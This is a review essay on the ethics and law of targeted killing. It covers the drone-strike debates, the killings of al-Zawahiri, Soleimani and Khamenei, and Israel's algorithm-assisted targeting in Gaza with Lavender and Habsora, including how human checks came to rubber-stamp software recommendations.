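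They also disagree about what would replace the drone. Chamayou compares its missile, which kills within 15 to 20 metres, with a soldier's hand grenade, which kills within three. Jeangène Vilmer thinks a cruise missile, with a radius of about 30 metres, is the fairer comparison, because the United States was not going to invade Pakistan. The other alternative he sees is attacks by Pakistani forces. In *Idéologie du drone*, the French original of the review, he reports that Pakistan's air force dropped 10,600 bombs on the north-western tribal areas between late 2008 and late 2010, and that one ground offensive in 2009 displaced 3.4 million people. Chamayou suspects that without drones there might have been no American attacks at all, because cruder weapons would have killed too many bystanders for Washington to accept the damage to its reputation.

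Contrary to his view, such strikes were possible without drones, since the United States fired cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. But it is harder to imagine 122 cruise missile attacks on Pakistan in a single year, or 122 raids like the one on Abbottabad. Drones may not have created the policy, but they seem to have turned it into a campaign. The philosopher Michael Walzer, whom Jeangène Vilmer cites as an ally because Walzer defends some drone strikes, warned that such good technology would tempt its users to relax their criteria.

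Férey's view of drones is closer to Jeangène Vilmer's than to Chamayou's. She calls the drone "a metonymy for a War on Terror whose legality is contested", meaning that people who denounce the drone are really objecting to the war. Archambault fairly complains that she says too little about technology and air power. Férey is right that the drone does not define targeted killing, but she asks how liberal states came to accept the practice, and a weapon that spares their own soldiers and has a reputation for accuracy must be part of the answer. Archambault's wider category of air power also fits the evidence better than Chamayou's focus on the drone, because Israel carried out its best-known killings with helicopters and bombs.

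Two other explanations, both of which Férey could accept, give the drone a smaller or more specific role. Ifri's *Drones-tueurs et éliminations ciblées* (2013) attributes the rise of the strikes partly to bureaucratic politics in Washington and to local constraints in Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia. Mignot-Mahdavi argues in *Drones and International Law* that drone programmes speed up a form of war in which states look for dangerous individuals instead of responding to hostile acts.

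French practice gives some support to Férey's side. When France bought unarmed Reaper drones from the United States in 2013, Chamayou treated the purchase as importing an American method. Jeangène Vilmer replied that drivers who buy American cars do not adopt American traffic law, and that Britain had armed drones without American doctrine. Britain's strike on its own citizens in Syria two years later weakened that example. But France was killing chosen enemies before its drones carried weapons. President François Hollande told two journalists in 2016 that he had authorised at least four secret killings, and *The global targeted killings bandwagon* (Colonomos, 2017) counted France among the states that had taken up the practice. France armed its Reapers in December 2019 and has since killed jihadist leaders in the Sahel with both drones and special forces.

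### Consent and sovereignty

Férey claims that targeted killings reinforce the sovereign order, although a strike in another country looks like an attack on that country's sovereignty and many critics argue that repeated strikes keep weak states weak. Her claim depends a good deal on consent. The Yemeni government agreed to the first American drone killing outside a war zone, that of the al-Qaeda member Abu Ali al-Harithi in Yemen in November 2002. According to a leaked diplomatic cable, President Ali Abdullah Saleh promised an American general in 2010 that Yemen would go on claiming the American bombs as its own. Jeangène Vilmer told Libération (2017) that violated sovereignty is often a false problem, because Pakistan's intelligence services wanted the strikes while Pakistani officials protested in public to calm opinion.

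Secret consent to foreign strikes seems a poor way to strengthen a state. A government that denounces strikes it has approved tells its citizens that foreigners can kill on its territory and that it cannot stop them. Pakistan's parliament demanded an end to the strikes in 2012, and the high court in Peshawar ruled them illegal a year later, so it is unclear whether the generals who agreed to them spoke for Pakistan. In Yemen, rebels took the capital in 2014, after twelve years of this kind of American help. The strikes alone did not cause the government's collapse, but they plainly did not give it a monopoly on violence.

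Férey's claim is more persuasive about the international order than about particular governments. Jihadist movements that reject existing borders threaten every state, so killing their leaders serves states in general. Even then, the claim holds only if the person killed challenged the international order and the killers themselves respect it. Bin Laden did challenge that order, but the commandos who killed him in Abbottabad did not respect it.

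### From al-Zawahiri to Khamenei

An American drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor, on the balcony of a house in Kabul on 31 July 2022. Robin (2023), in *Cibler Ayman Al-Zawahiri*, sets out the legal dispute that followed. Michael Schmitt and William Casey Biggerstaff, writing for an institute at the West Point military academy, considered it a textbook strike on a lawful target. The Australian lawyer Ben Saul considered it illegal, arguing that the United States had no recent al-Qaeda attack to repel and that its fight with the group was no longer intense enough to count as an armed conflict. President Joe Biden had said in 2021, when he withdrew from Afghanistan, that al-Qaeda was "decimated". The Taliban, who ruled in Kabul, had apparently not consented to the strike. American intelligence believed that al-Zawahiri encouraged attacks but did not plan them. The United States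 still considered him a lawful target because he was a member of al-Qaeda.

Robin considers two of Férey's four discourses, the legal and the moral, particularly relevant to the killing of al-Zawahiri. Biden hardly mentioned the law, but Robin finds two moral claims in his speech, that the world was now safer and that justice had been done for the 2001 attacks. The claim about justice is more awkward for defenders of targeted killing, who usually distinguish it from revenge by its preventive purpose. The Israeli army's chief lawyer had made that distinction a condition of targeted killing in 2002. Few people would call al-Zawahiri's death a political assassination, because he held no public office, but as Biden described it, it resembled a punishment without a trial.

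The United States extended targeted killing to state officials when it killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general, in Baghdad in January 2020. In *Qassem Soleimani, Targeted Killing of State Actors, and Executive Order 12,333*, Molloy identifies the strike as the drone programme's first against a member of a state's armed forces. The Trump administration first said that Soleimani posed an imminent threat. It then argued instead that he was responsible for American deaths, as Duroy and Trenta (2026) recount in *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?*.

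Israeli missiles killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's head of state, on 28 February 2026. They struck his compound in central Tehran at about 9.40 a.m., during a meeting of senior officials that the CIA had learned about in advance, according to Williams (2026), in *'Thought they'd never be caught'*. The attack also killed the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the defence minister, and Khamenei's daughter, son-in-law, daughter-in-law and infant granddaughter. Airwars (2026), which counts civilian casualties, recorded the relatives and several household employees as civilians but Khamenei as a militant, because he commanded the armed forces.

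Just Security's *Was Targeting Ayatollah Khamenei and Other Iranian Leaders Lawful?*, by Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt, defends a similar classification. Both think that the attack on Iran violated the United Nations Charter, but that once a war has begun, even an illegal one, whether a leader may be targeted depends only on whether he is a combatant or takes a direct part in hostilities. Schmitt considers Khamenei a combatant because he regularly exercised military command, while Milanovic considers him a civilian who took a direct part. Milanovic's view has a timing problem, because a civilian cannot easily be taking part in hostilities that start with his own death. Israel can answer that it was already at war with Iran. The United States cannot, though it could claim to have been helping Israel in that war. Verfassungsblog's *Killing Khamenei* (2026) also discusses whether an armed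 conflict already existed.

Milanovic and Schmitt call the debate about assassination misplaced. In reply, Just Security's article on the American ban calls the strike a textbook political assassination because it aimed to change Iran's regime. Trump's announcement supports that reading, since he told Iranians that this was their best chance to take back their country. But the two articles do not really contradict each other, because Milanovic and Schmitt are asking about the target's military role and their critics about the attackers' purpose. A killing can be lawful under the rules of war and still be done for political ends. Targeted killing owes its respectability to the contrast with political assassination, which assumes that a killing cannot be both, as Khamenei's was.

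His death also did not achieve the political aim. Mahroug (2026), in *Iran*, finds that the regime survived and that the Revolutionary Guards gained power at the expense of the clergy. The legal argument may last longer. Lawfare published the objection that if constitutional command of the armed forces makes a leader a combatant, every head of state becomes a lawful target in any war involving their country. Milanovic and Schmitt apply a narrower test, requiring that the leader actually take part in military decisions, but they accept that their reasoning would arguably cover a surprise strike on an American president or an Israeli prime minister.

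## Gaza: choosing targets with algorithms

Shehadeh, al-Zawahiri and Khamenei were leaders whom intelligence services had studied individually. In Gaza, Israel extended targeted killing to people so junior that it had not routinely tracked them before. Fighters led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. According to Israeli intelligence officers, the army then decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. Israel estimated that the wing had about 30,000 members. Analysts could not build that many files by hand, so the army turned to algorithmic targeting, in which software proposes people or buildings as targets from collected data. Férey has written about this in two works with different co-authors.

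### How the systems work

The army set up a division of several hundred people in 2019 to produce targets with AI. FMES's *Israël et le ciblage par l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), a French legal note, links the software to Momentum, a 2020 modernisation programme meant to let the army mount decisive offensives at short notice. Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, later said that analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the new system found 100 a day during the eleven-day war of May 2021. Yossi Sariel, a commander of the intelligence unit 8200, published a book that year in favour of such a system. He complained of a "human bottleneck", meaning that people were too slow at both finding and approving targets.

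According to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, the program Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel") processes more surveillance data than analysts could read and recommends buildings to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. The file on each target gives the number of civilians likely to die. If commanders set the limit at five, officers may strike any target with five or fewer expected civilian deaths.

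Lavender's developers supply it with data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the software learns which characteristics they share. Sariel's book gives examples of characteristics such a machine might use, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. Lavender then gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target, so they also determine how many people count as militants. One officer said that they lowered the threshold when targets ran short, and that with a broader definition of a Hamas operative the list filled with police officers and civil defence workers.

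Where's Daddy? tracks people on the list and alerts an officer when one of them enters the family home. The officers said the army preferred to attack there, usually at night, because a house is easier to find than a fighter in the field. It used unguided bombs on junior militants to save the expensive ones. Two officers said that in the first weeks they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and that the army sometimes accepted more than 100 for a senior commander. An American general, Peter Gersten, described much lower limits in the war against Islamic State, typically no civilian deaths for a low-level commander and 30 for someone like bin Laden.

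### The reporting and the army's reply

Most of this account comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigations for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. The Reuters Institute's *As Israeli mainstream TV ignores Gazans’ suffering, these outlets expose surveillance, brutality* describes both as small outlets funded by readers and grants. The November 2023 article on Habsora drew on seven current and former members of the intelligence services, and the army had already announced that it used the program. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) drew on six officers who had served in the war and worked with the software.

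The six officers spoke anonymously, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems. The accounts also differ on timing. According to the investigation, the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but one officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants, the practice that made Lavender notorious, took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs.

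In its reply to the Guardian, the Israeli army (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. The army said that analysts must check each target independently and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike. It also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

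Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts. They are partly compatible on what Lavender is, since a database can hold scores. The army's denial of any prediction is harder to accept, because in 2023 the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. Both accounts of human checks may be accurate, since the army cites its rules and the officers describe their practice, but the officers also say their superiors authorised the shortcut. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the army uses in Gaza, found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that using them risks violations of the laws of war.

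### Three sets of errors

In *From Ukraine to Gaza* (2024), Férey and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who heads Ifri's centre on the geopolitics of technology, compare how two armies use AI. Ukraine uses it to offset Russia's greater numbers, while Israel uses it to extend its superiority over a weaker enemy. The article calls Israel's reliance on military AI disastrous and blames three sets of errors.

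One was poor data. The army looked for communication habits typical of militants, such as changing phones, but journalists and human rights activists do the same, and so do people who have fled bombing and use whatever phone they find. The war therefore made civilians resemble militants more closely in the data. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data also included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants, and that this made the software more likely to flag other civilians with similar habits.

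Another factor was overconfidence in the software while Israelis were demanding a fast, hard response. Officers spent about twenty seconds on each person Lavender proposed, despite a reported error rate of 10 percent. Some people came under suspicion because they had the same name as a militant.

The article presents the twenty seconds as general practice, but the figure comes from one officer, whom +972 calls B. Local Call's editor, Meron Rapoport, says that the check took no more than twenty seconds "in some cases". B. listened to find out whether the voice was a man's, because Hamas's military wing has no women. A longer check of this kind would still not have caught a man whom Lavender had flagged by mistake.

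The remaining error concerns doctrine. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde argue that the way of targeting allowed so many civilian deaths that it was already legally suspect, above all under the rule of proportionality, and that AI made it look rational. Commanders are at fault for this error because they set the permitted number of deaths.

According to the article, human checks fail because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. An operator knows what kinds of data went into a recommendation, such as phone taps or drone images, but not their exact content, and sometimes even the programmers cannot explain the result. The operator assumes that the machine has calculated better than a person could, and agrees. The article uses the philosopher Günther Anders's term "Promethean gap" for the distance between what technology can do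 and people's capacity to grasp it and take responsibility for it. It concludes that keeping a human "in the loop" is not enough to guarantee meaningful control.

*Iron Swords*, an Ifri study of the war's first year that Férey wrote with a French army officer (Férey and Néron-Bancel, 2025), finds a similar trust in technology before the war. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 warned that Hamas was rehearsing an invasion. Her superiors dismissed the warning as unrealistic, and algorithms in an information system that Sariel had set up blocked her report.

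Automation bias explains only part of what the officers described. They said that they had to treat Lavender's output almost as an order and did not have to look at the raw intelligence. An analyst may obey such an instruction without overestimating the machine, and B. said that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The bias better explains why commanders approved the lists after one encouraging test. The article's conclusion still holds, and this objection makes it more practical. A human check gives control only if the person has the evidence, time and authority to refuse.

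### What a 10 percent error rate means

The figure of 37,000 people is a peak, according to B., and the number changed with the threshold. The error rate comes from a check that analysts made by hand on a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged 90 percent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. Because the analysts sampled the flagged people, and not the whole population, it makes sense to apply the rate to the list:

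- 37,000 people × 10 percent = 3,700 people wrongly flagged
- 37,000 people × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours of checking

The calculation assumes that the sample was typical of the list at its peak and that every name received twenty seconds. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the number of wrong names could be between about 2,400 and 5,000. The true figure may be higher, because a lower threshold adds people who resemble militants less. It also depends on what the analysts counted as affiliation. They might have counted a civil defence worker on Hamas's payroll as correctly identified, even if that person was a civilian in law.

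Ten officers could do 206 hours of checking in less than three working days. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 37,000 hours, or about fifteen eight-hour days for 300 analysts, and longer if the list kept changing. The short checks were still a choice, because a large army could have done a serious review if it had been willing to strike more slowly.

In what they call a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate, Férey and Néron-Bancel assume that the army attacked all 3,700 wrongly flagged people at home, with an average of five others around them. This gives 18,500 civilian deaths, which they say is roughly the estimated toll after 35 days. But the toll on 11 November, the thirty-sixth day, was 11,078, according to the United Nations data in +972's report on Habsora. Applying the same assumption to the 33,300 correctly flagged people would add 166,500 dead bystanders, many times the toll.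 The army said it struck 15,000 targets of all kinds in those 35 days, so it cannot have bombed 37,000 homes. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that thousands of people were probably on the list by mistake. It is not known how many of them the army attacked.

### The four discourses applied to software

The 2024 article does not use the four discourses from Férey's book, so applying them to algorithmic targeting is an inference, though they fit the public defence of such targeting well.

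The army describes its software as mere tools for analysts, a version of the traditionalist claim that the practice is normal. It adds that every law-abiding country treats members of armed groups as lawful targets, and that developed armies everywhere use unguided bombs. These statements may all be true, but they don't address the new practice of killing low-ranking men at home by the thousand. *Iron Swords* notes that the army had earlier considered it "particularly brutal" to kill commanders with their families and had done so sparingly. In 2003, after the outcry over the bomb on Shehadeh's house, the army used only a quarter-ton bomb against a meeting of Hamas leaders, to spare the neighbours, and the leaders escaped.

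The legal discourse relies on membership of an armed group. Barak's judgment required well-verified information about the particular person, whereas an accuracy of 90 percent applies to a list as a whole. One officer said that the army treated mistakes "statistically". Human analysts also make mistakes, and without an error rate for the older method nobody can say that Lavender was worse on any single name. But the older method required officers to cross-check the evidence on each person, which gave them a chance to find their mistakes, and it produced only a few dozen targets. A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths is harder to defend than these errors, because proportionality requires a judgement about each attack. The army denies that it set such allowances.

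Counting targets is an example of the consequentialist discourse. A source in the target division said that superiors judged its staff by how many targets they produced. Férey objects that effectiveness becomes the standard for everything else. Her objection applies fully here, since the number of targets does not even measure military success.

*Iron Swords* judges the war by its military results and sets aside its moral and political legitimacy, an odd choice for the author of that objection. Férey and Néron-Bancel defend the choice by saying that Israel justified its conduct as militarily rational. By that standard, they find that Israel only partly succeeded. Israel estimated that after a year its army had dismantled 22 of Hamas's 24 battalions and killed about 17,000 fighters. But it still had to negotiate with Hamas, and most of the freed hostages came home through negotiation.

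B. makes the best case for the substantial discourse, which appeals to liberal values. He said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Anger does distort judgement, but the people who set the thresholds and the number of permitted deaths were living through the same events, and several officers described a mood of revenge. The army said that Habsora allowed precise strikes with minimal harm to civilians. Yet on 9 October 2023 its spokesman, Daniel Hagari, had said that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy".

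Algorithmic targeting also falls well short of the openness that Férey's democratic test requires. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed. The public learned of Lavender from a leak. Meanwhile, Israel used AI for what Férey's book would call legitimation. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde report that it made images to justify the war, including an official video of how Gaza might have looked without Hamas.

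### The act and the tool

In her book, Férey locates what is new about targeted killing in the act, not the weapon. The 2024 article seems to take a different view. It describes one school of thought that sees technology as a neutral means to the same end, and another that sees it as "performative", changing the missions that soldiers receive. It concludes that AI has led armies to use force much more widely and much faster, a position close to that of the performative school.

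Much of the conflict disappears because Lavender helps to decide whom to kill, whereas a drone carries out a decision already made. Lavender is therefore part of the act that interested Férey. The order of events also fits her thesis, which would predict that the political choice came first. According to the officers, the army decided to target all ranks, and then needed software because analysts could not keep up.

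Some of the disagreement remains. *Iron Swords* says that killing everyone linked to Hamas was a "pipe dream" until data and computing power made it possible, so the policy could not have existed without the technology that carried it out. Once the system existed, officers lowered the threshold to meet the demand for more targets, which changed who counted as an enemy. Férey's book can accommodate this only by giving technology a larger part in the choice than it gave the drone. Archambault's complaint that Férey had said too little about technology looks stronger after Gaza.

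*Iron Swords* cites the book in a passage headed "Large-scale targeted assassinations" and compares Lavender to American signature strikes. Both rely on patterns of behaviour, but Lavender scores people whose names are in a database, so the main doubt is whether they are militants. Identity is also in doubt when a man has given his phone to his brother, which B. said was a common cause of mistakes.

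Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde discussed these questions in October 2025 at CRASH, a research centre of Médecins Sans Frontières. The centre's notice, *Gaza, Ukraine. How AI and drones are transforming the violence of war* (MSF-CRASH, 2025), lists Férey's book among the references. It argues that armed forces long presented AI and drones as a way to limit casualties, and that the wars in Gaza and Ukraine contradict this claim. This is the organisers' wording, but it is close to the conclusion of the 2024 article.

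### Minab, Geneva and the courts

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 raised a similar dispute. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven, a military system that uses AI, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence of a fault in its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had published no findings by late November. The strike was not a targeted killing, and its closest parallel in Gaza is Habsora, which proposes buildings as targets. Even if Palantir is right, the main question is whether people have time to catch errors, because software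 that works as designed will still pass on an outdated record.

Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of talks. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments have not decided whether it will bind them. Rules limited to weapons that choose and attack targets on their own would not cover Lavender, because an officer approved each strike. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde wanted broader regulation of military AI, and their point about the human "in the loop" shows why merely requiring human approval would change little.

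Férey has since looked to national courts. Her article "Le droit international humanitaire à l'heure des prédateurs" ("International humanitarian law in the age of predators"), in Politique étrangère (2026), argues that these courts must make international law effective. States have written the conventions into their own law, created criminal offences, trained specialised magistrates and set up ways to cooperate. The article is more hopeful about law than the book, which objected that legal debate replaces moral debate, although a critic of legal excuses can consistently want trials. In the same issue, de Roucy-Rochegonde argues that AI spreads responsibility thinly and reduces a soldier's will to approving what a system proposes. A prosecutor would face that difficulty in a case about Lavender, because one person chose the training data, another set the threshold, and a third listened for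 a man's voice.
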